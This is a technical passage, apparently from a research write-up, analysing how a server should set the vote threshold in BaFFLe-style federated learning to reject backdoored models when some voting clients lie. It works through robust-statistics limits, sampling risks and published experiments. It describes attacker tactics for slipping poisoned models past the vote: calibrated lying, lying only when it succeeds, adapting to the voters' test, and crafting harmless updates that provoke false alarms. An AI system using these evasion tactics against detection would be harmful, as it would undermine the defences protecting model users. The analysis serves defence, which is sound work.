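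If there are more liars than this and they always lie, clean models would draw more objections than poisoned ones, and a server that noticed could reverse its verdicts. The liars can prevent this by lying just often enough that a vote is equally likely to be an objection whether the model is clean or poisoned. With ε = 0.4 and the same error rates, each liar could object to 87.5% of clean models and 12.5% of poisoned ones, which would again make every vote a coin toss.

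This argument applies a standard result in robust statistics, the study of methods that still work when some of the data are bad. In *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model*, Chen, Gao and Ren (2015) discuss a model in which each observation comes from an arbitrary source with probability ε. Their lower bound on the achievable error involves pairs of distributions whose total variation distance is at most ε/(1 − ε), because contamination can make such a pair look identical. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. For a vote with two possible values, it equals J, and J ≤ ε/(1 − ε) is equivalent to ε ≥ J/(1 + J).

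The liars would gain little by seeing the honest votes before casting their own. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) compares an adversary who sees all the data before acting with one who has to commit in advance. Seeing the data helps the adversary no more than an arbitrarily small percentage increase in ε would, up to constant factors in the amount of data needed.

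#### A fixed number of liars

Mo, Hespanha and Sinopoli (2012), in *Robust detection in the presence of integrity attacks*, find a limit of one half even for an attacker that knows the truth and every measurement, and can alter a fixed number of the measurements. They show that if the attacker can alter at least half, the best detector ignores the measurements and relies on prior information. If it can alter fewer than half, the best detector is a threshold rule based on how far the measurements are from two reference sets.

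Their limit is higher because a fixed number of liars can't cancel out every case in which unusually many honest voters are right. Suppose that exactly four of ten voters are liars, which is above the limit of 1/3, and that honest voters never raise false alarms but miss half of all backdoors. At q = 5, the liars still can't block a clean model, and the server catches a poisoned one whenever at least five of the six honest voters spot the backdoor, which happens 11% of the time. With 40 liars among 100 voters and q = 41, the detection rate is only 0.3%, and it keeps falling towards zero as the numbers grow. So when the share of liars is between J/(1 + J) and one half, the server can learn a little from a small vote, but it learns less from a larger vote with the same share of liars.

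#### Liars who do not know the truth

The limit also depends on what the liars know. Engineers have studied the same problem in networks of sensors that each send one bit, such as "signal" or "no signal", to a fusion centre, which combines the bits into one decision. The sensors correspond to clients and the fusion centre to the server. In *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*, Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2013) assume that compromised sensors have only their own noisy readings and can do no more than invert the resulting verdicts. They prove that at least half of the sensors must be compromised to make the fusion centre "blind", meaning that the bits it receives add nothing to the information it already had. This holds however accurate the sensors are.

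The accuracy drops out because a liar who inverts a verdict is only as well informed as an honest voter. Such a liar objects to clean models with probability 1 − a and to poisoned ones with probability b, a difference of J. One inverting liar therefore cancels one honest voter. A liar who knows the truth achieves a difference of 1 and cancels 1/J honest voters. More generally, if a liar's votes differ by K between clean and poisoned models, the votes become uninformative at

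ε = J/(J + K)

Setting K = J gives one half, and setting K = 1 gives J/(1 + J). Kailkhura and colleagues do not state the general formula, which is inferred from the blinding condition they use.

The difference is large when honest voters are poor judges. *Asymptotic Analysis of Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (Kailkhura, Han and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which sensors detect a real signal 60% of the time and report a false one 40% of the time, so J is 0.2. With 40% of the sensors compromised, liars who invert their own readings can at best bring the two rates to 52% and 48%. The fusion centre can still tell these rates apart in principle, but it would need about 1,700 sensors to be right 95% of the time. Liars who knew the truth could make both rates exactly 50% with only a sixth of the sensors.

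Marano, Matta and Tong (2009) earlier assumed, in *Distributed Detection in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks*, that compromised sensors know the truth. Kailkhura and colleagues consider this unrealistic, though useful as a bound. They are surely right about sensors listening for a radio signal, but the assumption is realistic for a client vote, because the attacker's clients share what they know. The limit of one half is therefore too optimistic for federated learning unless honest voters never err. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025), an overview of this field, nevertheless gives one half as the limit for sensors that know the truth.

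#### Close to the limit

Votes lose most of their value well before the share of malicious voters reaches J/(1 + J), which is one third when a = b = 0.25. If 30% of the population is malicious, voters object to 47.5% of clean models and 52.5% of poisoned ones, and the server needs about 1,100 voters to keep each kind of failure to 5%, compared with the ten used in BaFFLe's experiments. If 33% is malicious, the rates are 49.75% and 50.25%. The gap between them is a tenth as large, so the server needs a hundred times as many voters.

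A threshold tuned to a particular share of liars can also fail outright if the true share is slightly higher. Vallinayagam and colleagues prove this for a standard test designed for a known level of contamination. For suitable distributions, a relatively tiny underestimate makes the sum of the two error probabilities approach 1, which is no better than ignoring the data. Their example uses observations with three possible values, but something similar can happen with two. Suppose a = 0, b = 0.5 and the estimated malicious share of the population is 30%. Objections should then come from 30% of voters on a clean model and 35% on a poisoned one, so the server sets q at 32.5% of n. If the true share is 33%, then 33% of voters object to a clean model and 33.5% to a poisoned one, and a vote with enough voters rejects nearly every model, clean or poisoned.

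Chen and colleagues analyse a test that doesn't depend on the share of liars. In the vote, the test would check whether the observed share of objections is closer to a or to 1 − b, which puts the threshold halfway between them. They guarantee that the test becomes reliable with enough data as long as ε is less than J/2. In the last example, q would be 25% of n and the vote would withstand any share of liars below a quarter, compared with a third for a server that knew the share exactly. When a = b, the halfway point is half the voters, and the vote can reach the full limit of J/(1 + J) even if the server doesn't know the share of liars.

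## How should the server pick a threshold when the number of liars is uncertain?

The limits derived so far take m as given, but m changes with every draw of voters. Andreina and colleagues draw ten voters at random from 100 clients in their CIFAR-10 experiments. If 20 of those clients were malicious, an average draw would contain two liars, but some would contain many more. The number follows a hypergeometric distribution, the standard one for draws without replacement:

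P(m = k) = C(20, k) · C(80, 10 − k) / C(100, 10)

where C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y items from x. Four or more liars turn up in 11.0% of draws, five or more in 2.5%, six or more in 0.4% and seven or more in 0.04%.

If honest voters never err, the liars can block a clean model when m ≥ q and pass a poisoned one when m ≥ 11 − q. Each of these percentages is therefore the risk of some failure at some threshold:

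| q | Wrongful rejection of a clean model | Missed poisoning of a poisoned model | At least one missed poisoning in 50 rounds | At least one in 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11.0% | 0.04% | 2% | 30% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 0.4% | 16% | 97% |
| 6 | 0.4% | 2.5% | 69% | over 99.9% |
| 7 | 0.04% | 11.0% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The last two columns assume that the attacker poisons the model whenever one of its clients is among the ten that train, which happens in 90.5% of rounds. The server draws the voters separately, because in BaFFLe the clients that vote on a model are the ones that train in the next round. At q = 5, a backdoor gets through in a given round with probability 0.905 × 0.00393, or about 0.0036. The chance that at least one gets through in T rounds is 1 − (1 − 0.0036)^T.

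Andreina and colleagues' tests on a stable model lasted 50 rounds, but the model took 10,000 rounds to become stable. Over 10,000 rounds, the probability of at least one backdoor getting through would be 97% even with q = 4.

Repetition matters less for wrongful rejections than for missed poisonings. A 2.5% risk of losing a clean round slows training by about 2.5%, however long training lasts. But a single missed poisoning may be enough for the attacker, who loses little from a failed attempt because the server can't tell which client was responsible. This is a reason to prefer q = 5 to q = 6, and perhaps q = 4 to q = 5, although the error-free range itself gives no reason to favor either end.

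An attacker who poisons at every opportunity does damage even when the attacks fail, because the server would correctly reject about nine models in ten and training would nearly stop. No threshold can prevent this. But the server would certainly notice, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden would poison less often. The risk would then grow with the number of attempts rather than the number of rounds.

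### Drawing more voters

BaFFLe's assumption that most voters are honest can fail by chance. If the server draws ten voters at random from 100 clients, at least half of them are liars 0.07% of the time when 10 clients are malicious, 2.5% when 20 are, 14% when 30 are and 36% when 40 are.

A larger random sample of voters is more likely to have about the same share of liars as the full set of clients. With 20 malicious clients among 100, going from 10 voters to 20 cuts the chance that liars make up at least half of the voters from 2.5% to 0.06%. With 41 voters the chance is zero, because even all 20 liars would be less than half.

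In a much larger population the chance never reaches zero, but Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from its expected value, shows how fast it falls. If a share ε of the population is malicious, the probability that at least half of n voters are liars is at most

e^(−2n(½ − ε)²)

For ε = 0.2, the exponent is −0.18n, and 77 voters bring the bound below one in a million, which keeps the total risk over 10,000 rounds to at most 1%. The number of voters needed rises quickly as ε approaches one half, to 173 at ε = 0.3 and 691 at ε = 0.4. Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound because it covers many kinds of data. An exact binomial calculation for ε = 0.2 requires only 51 voters.

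More voters mean more traffic. Without compression, 77 voters would download about 15 GB of past models in each round, compared with 2 GB for ten.

Using more voters has a second drawback if every voter also trains. If 1% of a large population is malicious, ten trainers include at least one malicious client in about 10% of rounds, while 77 trainers do so in 54%. With the larger vote, the server would catch more poisoned models, but the attacker could also make more of them. The server can avoid this by asking most of the voters only to vote, but this requires an extra exchange of messages.

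### Adding honest mistakes

Honest voters also make mistakes, so a threshold can fail even when the draw is favourable. Suppose there are ten voters, two of them liars, and the honest voters have a false-alarm rate of a = 0.05 and a miss rate of b = 0.2. Based on expected counts, the threshold q must satisfy 2.4 < q ≤ 6.4, so it can be 3, 4, 5 or 6.

If the eight honest voters err independently, the number of mistakes follows a binomial distribution. The liars block a clean model if at least q − 2 honest voters raise a false alarm, and they pass a poisoned one if fewer than q honest voters spot the backdoor. The table gives these risks, and next to them the risks when the ten voters come from 100 clients of whom 20 are malicious, so that two liars is only the average:

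| q | Wrongful rejection, exactly 2 liars | Wrongful rejection, random draw | Missed poisoning, exactly 2 liars | Missed poisoning, random draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34% | 45% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 5.7% | 19% | 1.0% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 5.9% | 5.6% | 10% |
| 6 | 0.04% | 1.2% | 20% | 27% |

All four thresholds are within the range, but with exactly two liars, the risk of a wrongful rejection varies among them from one in three to one in 2,700.

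The random draw makes every figure worse. At q = 5, it multiplies the risk of a wrongful rejection by ten, mostly because of draws with four or more liars. A server that plugs the average number of liars into the formula will therefore greatly underestimate the risk.

An attacker who keeps trying also succeeds sooner when honest voters make mistakes. At q = 5, a backdoor gets through about once in 280 rounds if honest voters make no mistakes, but about once in 11 rounds with these error rates. With the same error rates and q = 4, it gets through about once in 40 rounds.

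#### Mistakes that voters share

The binomial calculation assumes that honest voters make mistakes independently, which they probably don't. Andreina and colleagues note that early in training, when the model is still unstable, an honest update can considerably change the error rates of some classes. Many voters would see the same change and object.

Suppose that honest voters never object to nine clean models out of ten, but that each of them has a 50% chance of objecting to the tenth, which happens to be unusual. The average false-alarm rate is still 5%. With two liars among ten voters and q = 5, however, the server now rejects 8.6% of clean models instead of 0.6%. Three or more false alarms in the same round were a rare coincidence when the mistakes were independent, and now they have a common cause. (At q = 3, where a single false alarm is enough, the risk actually falls from 34% to 10%,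 because the mistakes are concentrated in fewer rounds.)

Shared oversights are more worrying because an attacker can cause them deliberately. Suppose every honest voter notices three backdoors in four, but 80% of honest voters miss the fourth because it is so narrow. The average miss rate is still 20%, but at q = 4 the server now accepts 24% of poisoned models instead of 1%. Lowering q to 3 only reduces this to 20%. An attacker who can work out which backdoors are narrow enough would use only those, and would succeed 94% of the time at q = 4.

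Selecting more voters doesn't help here. Independent mistakes average out in a large vote, but if 80% of honest voters miss a backdoor, only about 20% will object, however many vote. The calculations for large votes, including the one for 77 voters above, are reliable only to the extent that honest voters judge correctly and make mistakes independently.

### Weighing a lost round against a backdoor

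The two kinds of failure are not equally bad, and clean and poisoned models are not equally common. Let s be the share of models that are poisoned, and let C be the damage done by accepting one, measured in lost rounds of training. The expected cost of a vote is then

(1 − s) · P(wrongful rejection) + s · C · P(missed poisoning)

and the best q is the one that makes this smallest. With the random draw in the last table, s = 10% and C = 40, the cost is 0.42 lost rounds at q = 3, 0.28 at q = 4 and 0.46 at q = 5, so the server should choose 4. The best threshold for other values of s and C is:

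| Share of models that are poisoned | C = 10 | C = 40 | C = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 10% | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 40% | 4 | 3 | 2 |

With ten voters, no single threshold suits all these cases. In the bottom right corner, q = 2 would reject 74% of clean models. A server facing so many damaging attacks might do better to stop training until it finds the source.

C depends on how long a backdoor lasts. In Andreina and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, backdoors inserted in the first few hundred rounds largely disappeared within one round, because the model was still changing quickly. Near the end of training they last longer, and a backdoor in the final model may stay in use for months. False alarms are also more common early on. Both facts favour starting with a high threshold, or no vote at all, and using a lower threshold once the model is stable.

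If backdoors last, adding up the harm round by round eventually overstates the total, because a second backdoor of the same kind adds little. The formula is suitable when few attacks are expected to succeed or when later training removes each backdoor in time.

The attacker can choose s, the share of models that are poisoned, up to a limit set by how often malicious clients are selected to train. If the server draws ten trainers per round from 100 clients, a single malicious client takes part in a tenth of the rounds, so s is at most 10%. With 20 malicious clients, s can be as high as 90%. The attacker can also poison more often when the threshold q is high and success is likely. If the server sets q from the share of poisoned models seen in the past, that share could rise as a result.

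*A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* describes Neyman–Pearson detection, a way to choose a threshold without knowing s or C. The designer limits one kind of error and then minimizes the other. Radar engineers usually limit false alarms, but a server worried about backdoors would limit missed poisonings. With the same random draw, a 3% limit on missed poisonings allows q = 4 at most, and the server loses 19% of clean rounds. A 1% limit requires q = 3, and the server loses 45%. Choosing the limit still requires judging how harmful each kind of error is, but "we accept one backdoor in 33 attempts" is probably easier to discuss than a value for C.

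### The optimal counting rule

Kailkhura and colleagues derive the best threshold for the sensor networks described earlier, in which a fusion centre combines one-bit reports. Let u be the probability that a randomly drawn voter, honest or lying, objects to a clean model, and v the probability that such a voter objects to a poisoned one. With 20% informed liars and the error rates above, u = 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.24 and v = 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

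Each objection is then evidence of poisoning and multiplies the odds that the model is poisoned by v/u, or 2.67. Each vote for the model multiplies them by (1 − v)/(1 − u), or 0.47. The server should reject the model if the resulting odds, multiplied by C, are at least 1. With s = 10% and C = 40, the starting odds are 1 to 9, and multiplying them by C gives 4.4. Four objections and six votes in favour multiply this by 0.57, giving 2.5, so the server rejects the model. Three objections and seven votes in favour multiply it by 0.10, giving 0.45, so the server accepts it.

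Solving for the number of objections gives

q = [ln((1 − s)/(s·C)) + n · ln((1 − u)/(1 − v))] / ln[v(1 − u) / (u(1 − v))]

rounded up to a whole number. In the example this is (−1.49 + 7.47)/1.73 = 3.5, so q = 4, the same as in the cost table. Kailkhura and colleagues count both errors as equally costly, so their version has C = 1. The general form follows from the cost-based test in *A Game-Theoretic Approach*, which weighs each wrong decision by how much worse it is than the right one.

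The costs and the share of poisoned models appear only in the first term, which doesn't grow with n. For these values of s and C, they lower the unrounded threshold by 0.9 votes compared with the threshold for a server that weighs both failures equally and expects half of all models to be poisoned. Because that adjustment is large with ten voters but trivial with 100, a server with many voters needs only a rough estimate of the costs, as long as it knows u and v fairly well.

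The difficulty with Kailkhura and colleagues' rule is that it assumes the fusion centre knows the share of liars, how they lie and how often a true reading gives the wrong verdict. It also assumes that all voters are equally accurate and that their votes are independent once the truth is fixed. If voters share mistakes, the rule treats ten objections with a common cause as ten separate pieces of evidence.

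The liars in Kailkhura and colleagues' model know only their own readings. The formula still works for liars who know more, because u and v can describe any kind of liar, but what the liars know affects how they should behave. Kailkhura and colleagues prove that if the fusion centre always uses a simple majority, the most damaging policy is always to object, always to approve or always to invert the reading. This proof requires the share of liars to be below a limit that depends on the sensors' accuracy. If the centre knows the liars' policy and uses the optimal threshold, inverting is the most damaging for any share up to one half. These results don't carry over to the informed liars in a client vote.

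### Knowing the number of liars or only the probability

A server might have either the probability that each client is malicious or the exact number of liars voting. *Optimum Fusion of Possibly Corrupted Reports for Distributed Detection in Multi-Sensor Networks* (Abrardo, Barni and colleagues, 2015) derives the best rule for each case when the same sensors report on several decisions in a row.

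The rule considers every possible sequence of true answers and picks the one that best explains the reports. If only the probability α that a sensor is malicious is available, the rule scores each sensor separately, as (1 − α) times the chance that an honest sensor would have sent those reports, plus α times the chance that a malicious one would have. The sequence's score is the product of these sensor scores. If the exact number k of liars is available, the sensors are no longer independent, because finding one liar leaves fewer among the rest. The rule must then add up the scores for every possible set of k liars. With nine liars among 20 sensors there are 167,960 such sets, although a later paper by the same group reduces the work to about 108 steps by reusing partial results.

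In one simulation, ten sensors reported on ten decisions and 40% were malicious. When the fusion centre knew only the probability that a sensor was malicious, the most damaging liars caused an error rate of 26.6%. When it knew that exactly four were malicious, the error rate was only 1.0%.

Most of this gap probably comes from randomness in the number of liars. If each of ten sensors is malicious with probability 0.4, the liars outnumber the honest sensors 16.6% of the time and tie with them 20.1% of the time. If the centre is always wrong when liars are the majority and guesses when there is a tie, its error rate is 16.6% + 10.0% = 26.6%, the same as in the simulation.

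The later paper *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Optimum Decision Fusion in the Presence of Byzantines* (Abrardo, Barni and colleagues, 2015) shows the same pattern for 20 sensors and four decisions. The error rate was 3.5% when the probability of being malicious was 0.3, 19.2% when it was 0.4, and 33.1% when it was 0.45. The same calculation of majorities and ties gives 3.3%, 18.6% and 32.9%. Even the best possible rule fails when too many of the voters drawn are malicious, which supports drawing more voters before refining the rule.

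Abrardo and colleagues also study a centre that has to guess how often the liars invert their readings. With six liars among 20 sensors, the liars do most harm by inverting half of their readings at random, which makes their reports worthless, but the error rate is only 0.04%. Always inverting would help the centre, which could identify the liars over several decisions and reverse their reports. With eight liars, neither side has a single best choice, and each has to vary its behaviour unpredictably. With nine, the liars do best by always inverting, and the error rate rises to 5.5%. Abrardo and colleagues also give a rule for a centre that knows only that fewer than half of the sensors are malicious.

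A server that runs a client vote can make little use of these joint rules. In a single vote it cannot tell one voter from another, so it can use only the number of objections. The rules' advantage comes from seeing the same voters repeatedly, but in BaFFLe the voters change every round. With 100 clients, each votes about once in ten rounds, so collecting ten verdicts from the same client takes about 100 rounds. With the 3,550 clients in the experiments on handwritten characters, each would vote about once in 355 rounds. Keeping a long-term reputation for each client is a different approach that accepts this delay.

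### Why the number of liars is hard to estimate

All of these calculations need the share of malicious clients as an input. Andreina and colleagues say in their threat model that they will discuss how to estimate n_M, the number of malicious voters, but they later calculate how many malicious voters the vote can tolerate. Their limits of 3.33 and 3.75 malicious voters out of ten don't depend on how many clients are actually malicious.

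Kailkhura and colleagues suggest in a footnote that a fusion centre could learn the share of liars by watching the reports over time, and leave the method to others. In a client vote, the server could measure how often voters object to models that seem clean, but that rate alone doesn't separate liars from honest mistakes. With 20% informed liars and a 5% false-alarm rate among honest voters, 24% of votes would be objections. The same figure would result from 10% liars and a false-alarm rate of about 16%, or from no liars and a false-alarm rate of 24%. Collecting more votes would make the 24% estimate more precise but wouldn't show which combination produced it.

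To separate them, the server would need to know the false-alarm rate from another source, such as a trial with trusted clients whose data is as uneven as everyone else's. The server could also ask for votes on a model it had poisoned itself, but malicious clients who share information would know the backdoor wasn't theirs and could vote honestly on the test.

Liars can also make themselves look much rarer than they are, even in a perfect record of past votes, by lying only when it works. The malicious voters in a round can count one another before they vote. If q = 5 and honest voters rarely raise false alarms, four or fewer liars gain little by objecting to a clean model, so they can vote honestly instead. With 20 malicious clients among 100, they would then lie about clean models in only 2.5% of rounds.

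The share of malicious clients can also change. Andreina and colleagues describe federated learning as open to any device, so an attacker may be able to register new clients after the server has made its estimate. The attacker can also keep its devices online all day, while honest phones are available only some of the time, which would make malicious clients more common among the available voters than in the whole population.

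The server therefore has to assume a share, and it can check how much depends on that assumption. With ten voters from 100 clients, a = 0.05 and b = 0.2, the risks are:

| Malicious clients among 100 | Wrongful rejection at q = 4 | Missed poisoning at q = 4 | Wrongful rejection at q = 5 | Missed poisoning at q = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.9% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% |
| 20 | 19% | 2.8% | 5.9% | 10% |
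| 30 | 45% | 8.5% | 21% | 23% |

If the server assumes 10 malicious clients and there are really 30, the risk of missing a poisoned model is 13 times the estimate at q = 4 and seven times the estimate at q = 5. Setting q = 4 still misses far fewer backdoors in absolute terms, and its main failure is easier to notice. Suddenly rejecting almost half of all models is a sign that something is wrong, while accepting a quarter of all poisoned models may cause no visible change.

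## What have experiments shown about the threshold?

Few people have measured how well this vote works. Möllering tested a single threshold in 2019, Andreina and colleagues compared seven in 2020, and an independent group tested one of those seven in 2025. None of these studies describes a voter who lies. Their results show how often honest voters vote correctly, but the number of lying voters that the vote can withstand has only been calculated.

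### The first trial, at q = 3

Möllering tested her feedback loop on CIFAR-10, with an attack in every tenth round. Her rates are consistent with 300 poisoned and 2,700 clean models per run, and she ran nearly every setting twelve times. Each voter reduced the model's error rates for the ten classes to one number, and objected if that number was more than two or three standard deviations from its average over the last ten models.

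| What the voter measured | Limit (standard deviations) | Poisoned models rejected | Clean models rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change since the last model, rises and falls offsetting | 2 | 80% | 8% | 78% |
| The same | 3 | 5.5% | 0.5% | 78% |
| Change since the last model, ignoring direction | 2 | 56% | 31% | 54% |
| Squared differences between classes | 3 | 72% | 2.5% | 78% |
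| Absolute differences between classes | 3 | 48% | 1.5% | 78% |

The threshold was 3 in every row, but detection ranged from 5.5% to 80%. The first two rows differ only in the width of the voters' tolerance. If voters' tests hardly ever flag an update, no choice of q can compensate.

The individual voters were probably less accurate than the best row suggests. If ten honest voters err independently, they would reject 80% of poisoned models and 8% of clean ones at q = 3 if each objected to about 38% of poisoned models and 11% of clean ones. That makes J about 0.27, which is enough to withstand two liars among ten, but q = 3 is the only threshold in the safe range. Even at that threshold, two liars could block 60% of clean models and pass 36% of poisoned ones.

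The third row shows that a wrongful rejection can set training back by more than one round's work. Final accuracy was only 54%. The voters may have been rejecting the models that had changed most, which early in training are often the ones that have learned most. Backdoors can't explain the low accuracy, because training in the second row reached 78% even though nearly all of them got through. The number of lost rounds doesn't explain it either. When Möllering had the server do the testing with a different rule, the server rejected 82% of clean models and training still reached 69%.

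She also compared the clients with a server that held all 10,000 test pictures. Under one of its two best rules, the server caught 87% of poisoned models and rejected 15% of clean ones. Under the other, it caught 77% and rejected 9%. The client vote did about as well, even though the same pictures were spread over 100 clients and the ten voters had only about 1,000 between them. Dividing the pictures between the server and the clients and letting both test the model brought no clear gain. This caught 75% to 84% of poisoned models and rejected 11% to 22% of clean ones.

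### BaFFLe's comparison of thresholds

Andreina and colleagues switched to the outlier score and varied q from 3 to 9. They used the striped-wall backdoor on CIFAR-10 and the backdoor that mislabelled an entire class on FEMNIST, the set of handwritten characters. Each main test began with a stable model with accuracy above 90% and ran for 50 rounds. The server turned on voting after round 20, and one malicious client attacked in rounds 30, 35 and 40. They ran every setting five times.

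On CIFAR-10, the rate of missed poisonings fell steeply as the threshold q dropped from 9, and was close to zero at 7 and below. Lower thresholds led to slightly more rejections of clean models. Andreina and colleagues recommend a q of 5 to 7 because both error rates are low and nearly equal in that range. An operator more worried about backdoors than about lost rounds would choose 5, which led to the rejection of only 2% to 3% of clean rounds in these runs.

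The FEMNIST runs don't help in choosing q, because the vote made no mistakes at any value from 3 to 9. Every client noticed the backdoor, so a poisoned model presumably received objections from all ten voters. If three of them had lied, it would have received seven objections, and thresholds of 8 and 9 would have failed to reject it.

#### The length of the history mattered more than q

All these results used a history of 20 models. Andreina and colleagues also tried 10 and 30, keeping q at 5. They repeated each test with three divisions of the data, in which the clients held 90%, 95% or 99% of it and the server held the rest. The ranges for CIFAR-10 cover all three:

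| Models in the history | Clean models rejected by ten voters | Poisoned models missed by ten voters | Clean models rejected by the server alone | Poisoned models missed by the server alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7–2.1% | 0–10% | 16–19% | 0% |
| 20 | 2.1–2.9% | 0% | 11–19% | 0% |
| 30 | 0–2.1% | 20–60% | 2–17% | 0–40% |

With the longest history, the voters missed up to 60% of the attacks that they always caught with a history of 20 models. On FEMNIST, the vote accepted every model, poisoned or clean, when the history held 10 models, but made no mistakes when it held 20. A server that changes the history length therefore has to choose q again, and the best length for one task may be useless for another.

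With a history of 20, the server alone and the voters both caught every poisoned CIFAR-10 model, but the voters rejected far fewer clean models, because ten voters using the same test rarely produce five false alarms at once. Giving the server more data didn't reliably close this gap. Its false-alarm rate was 14% with 1% of the data, 19% with 5% and 11% with 10%.

The published results do not include the voters' own false-alarm rate, a, but the group's results give a rough idea of it. The group's rates for the three divisions of the data correspond to 11 wrongful rejections among about 420 clean models, or 2.6%. Ten independent voters would reach five objections that often if a were about 19%, which is at the top of the server's range. If the voters tend to make the same mistakes, a could be lower.

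#### Ten attacks per setting

The zeros in the table come from very few attacks. Three attacks in each of five runs should give 15 poisoned models per setting, but where the vote missed some, the published averages and standard deviations fit two attacks per run, or ten in total. A method that misses a quarter of attacks would still catch ten in a row 6% of the time. Pooling the three divisions of the data gives about 30 attacks without a miss, so a miss rate above 10% is unlikely. This applies only to this one backdoor on a model at this stage of training.

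Andreina and colleagues also chose the history length and the range for q from the same runs they used to report performance, which tends to make results look better than they would in new runs. Their main results, 100% detection with fewer than 5% false alarms, are for the best settings they found.

In a separate test early in training, the vote was switched on at about round 530, and attacks were made every 15 rounds until round 680. The vote missed only one of these attacks, on FEMNIST. The number of honest updates it rejected at this stage was not reported.

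### An attacker who knows the defence

Andreina and colleagues also tested the strongest attacker in their threat model, which knows q and runs the voters' test on its own data. The results count only poisoned models that passed that test. On CIFAR-10, the miss rates were:

| Share of data held by clients | Ordinary attack, ten voters | Adapted attack, ten voters | Adapted attack, server alone |
|---|---|---|---|
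| 90% | 0% | 11% | 33% |
| 95% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 99% | 11% | 0% | 33% |

The adapted models got past the server's vote six times but the clients' vote only once, which supports using clients as voters. When the server's vote was added to the clients' votes, none of these models got through.

The rates are all multiples of one ninth, so each 11% is probably a single model out of nine. In the last row, the voters missed an ordinary attack but caught every adapted one, a difference that is surely due to chance. Andreina and colleagues report that voters detected 95% to 100% of adapted attacks. This fits the three rows combined, where the voters missed one model in 27, but not the first row alone, where they missed 11%.

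The number of objections a model draws is more informative than whether the vote rejects it. On CIFAR-10, the vote caught nearly all ordinary attacks even at q = 7, so most of the models in those attacks must have drawn at least seven objections. Most of the adapted models drew five or more, but one that draws exactly five is rejected only if q is 5 or lower. The upper part of the recommended range, q = 6 or 7, is therefore safe only against attackers who haven't studied the defence.

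A threshold based on past attacks may therefore be too high for the next one. A server that relies on its own records also cannot tell a poisoned model that was accepted despite four objections from a clean model that drew four false alarms. The attacks it knows about were the easiest to notice, so it overestimates how well the voters detect poisoned models.

The attacker in these tests was also a single client. Andreina and colleagues argue that adding malicious clients makes an attack harder to spot only for defences that inspect individual updates, which BaFFLe does not do. But malicious clients could pool their data. Twenty of them with 500 pictures each would have 10,000 pictures to use in predicting the honest clients' verdicts, as many as the server had in Möllering's thesis. BaFFLe's tests don't cover this case.

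### Harmless updates that look suspicious

An attacker might also be able to raise the false-alarm rate. Voters measure how much a model's errors have changed but can't tell why. A malicious client could therefore submit an update that contains no backdoor but shifts the error rates of a few classes, and honest voters would object. With two liars among ten voters and q = 5, raising the honest false-alarm rate from 5% to 30% would increase the share of clean models the liars could block from 0.6% to 45%.

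Andreina and colleagues did not test this, although their warning about honest updates early in training describes the same effect happening by accident. An attacker who only wants to stop training doesn't need the trick, because an obvious backdoor also gets the round rejected. But the trick would be hard to prove, because even a server that could inspect the update would find no backdoor, only a client whose data seemed unusual.

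If the server accepts harmless but unusual models, they might also make the voters more lenient later. Andreina and colleagues suspect that voters with a history of 30 missed so many attacks because a new outlier stands out less in a history with many small outliers. The harmless models could fill a shorter history with outliers in the same way, making the next backdoor harder to notice.

### An independent test in 2025

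BaFFLe's figures are about six years old, but the attack it was tested against, a backdoor inserted by model replacement, is still in use. *CARVY-FL* (2026) treats it as the primary threat. The most informative later test of BaFFLe is in *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2025). It ran BaFFLe at q = 5 on three image datasets and two text datasets, with ten clients, up to four of them malicious.

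In the main test of BaFFLe, the malicious clients attacked in every round from a certain point on. All ten clients trained in each round, so every model after that point was poisoned. The best BaFFLe could do was reject them all and keep the last clean model. This is a hard test, because a vote that misses 5% of poisoned models has a 40% chance of accepting at least one over ten rounds.

With four malicious clients, BaFFLe reduced the attack success rate (another name for backdoor accuracy) by about 25 percentage points on average, but the rate stayed above 45%. On CIFAR-10 with uneven data, BaFFLe worked when one client in ten was malicious but became unreliable as the number grew. If all ten clients voted, q = 5 was within the range that is safe when honest voters make no errors, which is 5 to 6 with four liars. The number of liars alone therefore doesn't explain the failure, and honest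 voters must have missed backdoors, whether or not liars also contributed.

Zhang and colleagues attribute many of the misses to backdoors that barely affect ordinary inputs. Their picture backdoors added small patterns that left error rates on clean pictures almost unchanged, so voters had little to notice. The text backdoors did more damage to ordinary predictions, and BaFFLe detected them more reliably. The choice of pattern mattered even within one task. On evenly divided pictures of clothing, BaFFLe reduced the success rate of a copyright logo from 53% of inputs without a defence to 7%, but reduced that of an Apple logo only from 80% to 48%.

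In a further test with 20 clients sorting questions by topic, BaFFLe kept the attack success rate between 2% and 10%, even with eight malicious clients, when the rate without a defence was almost 100%. The visible side effects of the text backdoor probably helped. The threshold may have helped too, since q was 5 in the general set-up. If all 20 clients voted, a quarter of them could reject a model, but the eight malicious clients could then also have blocked every clean model.

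These results don't show how BaFFLe would perform under its intended conditions. In the main test, Zhang and colleagues used a history of ten models, the length at which BaFFLe's voters missed every attack on FEMNIST. Their image models had trained for only ten rounds when the attack began, compared with 10,000 in BaFFLe's main tests. They were also promoting a competing method, which examines each client's model separately and so can't be used with ordinary secure aggregation. Still, their test shows that q = 5 is not a safe default for every task and stage of training.

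### What lying voters would have changed

Zhang and colleagues do not say how their malicious clients voted. Möllering lists collaborating malicious clients among the questions she left open. Andreina and colleagues describe only a client that submits poisoned updates. They calculated their limits of 3.75 and 3.33 dishonest voters out of ten, but did not run votes with three dishonest voters and count how often the vote failed.

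A first check would not require any new training. A lying vote doesn't change the honest votes on the same model, so one can take a recorded vote by ten honest clients, replace some of them at random with liars who approve the poisoned model, and count again. At q = 5, the chance that the server then misses the model is:

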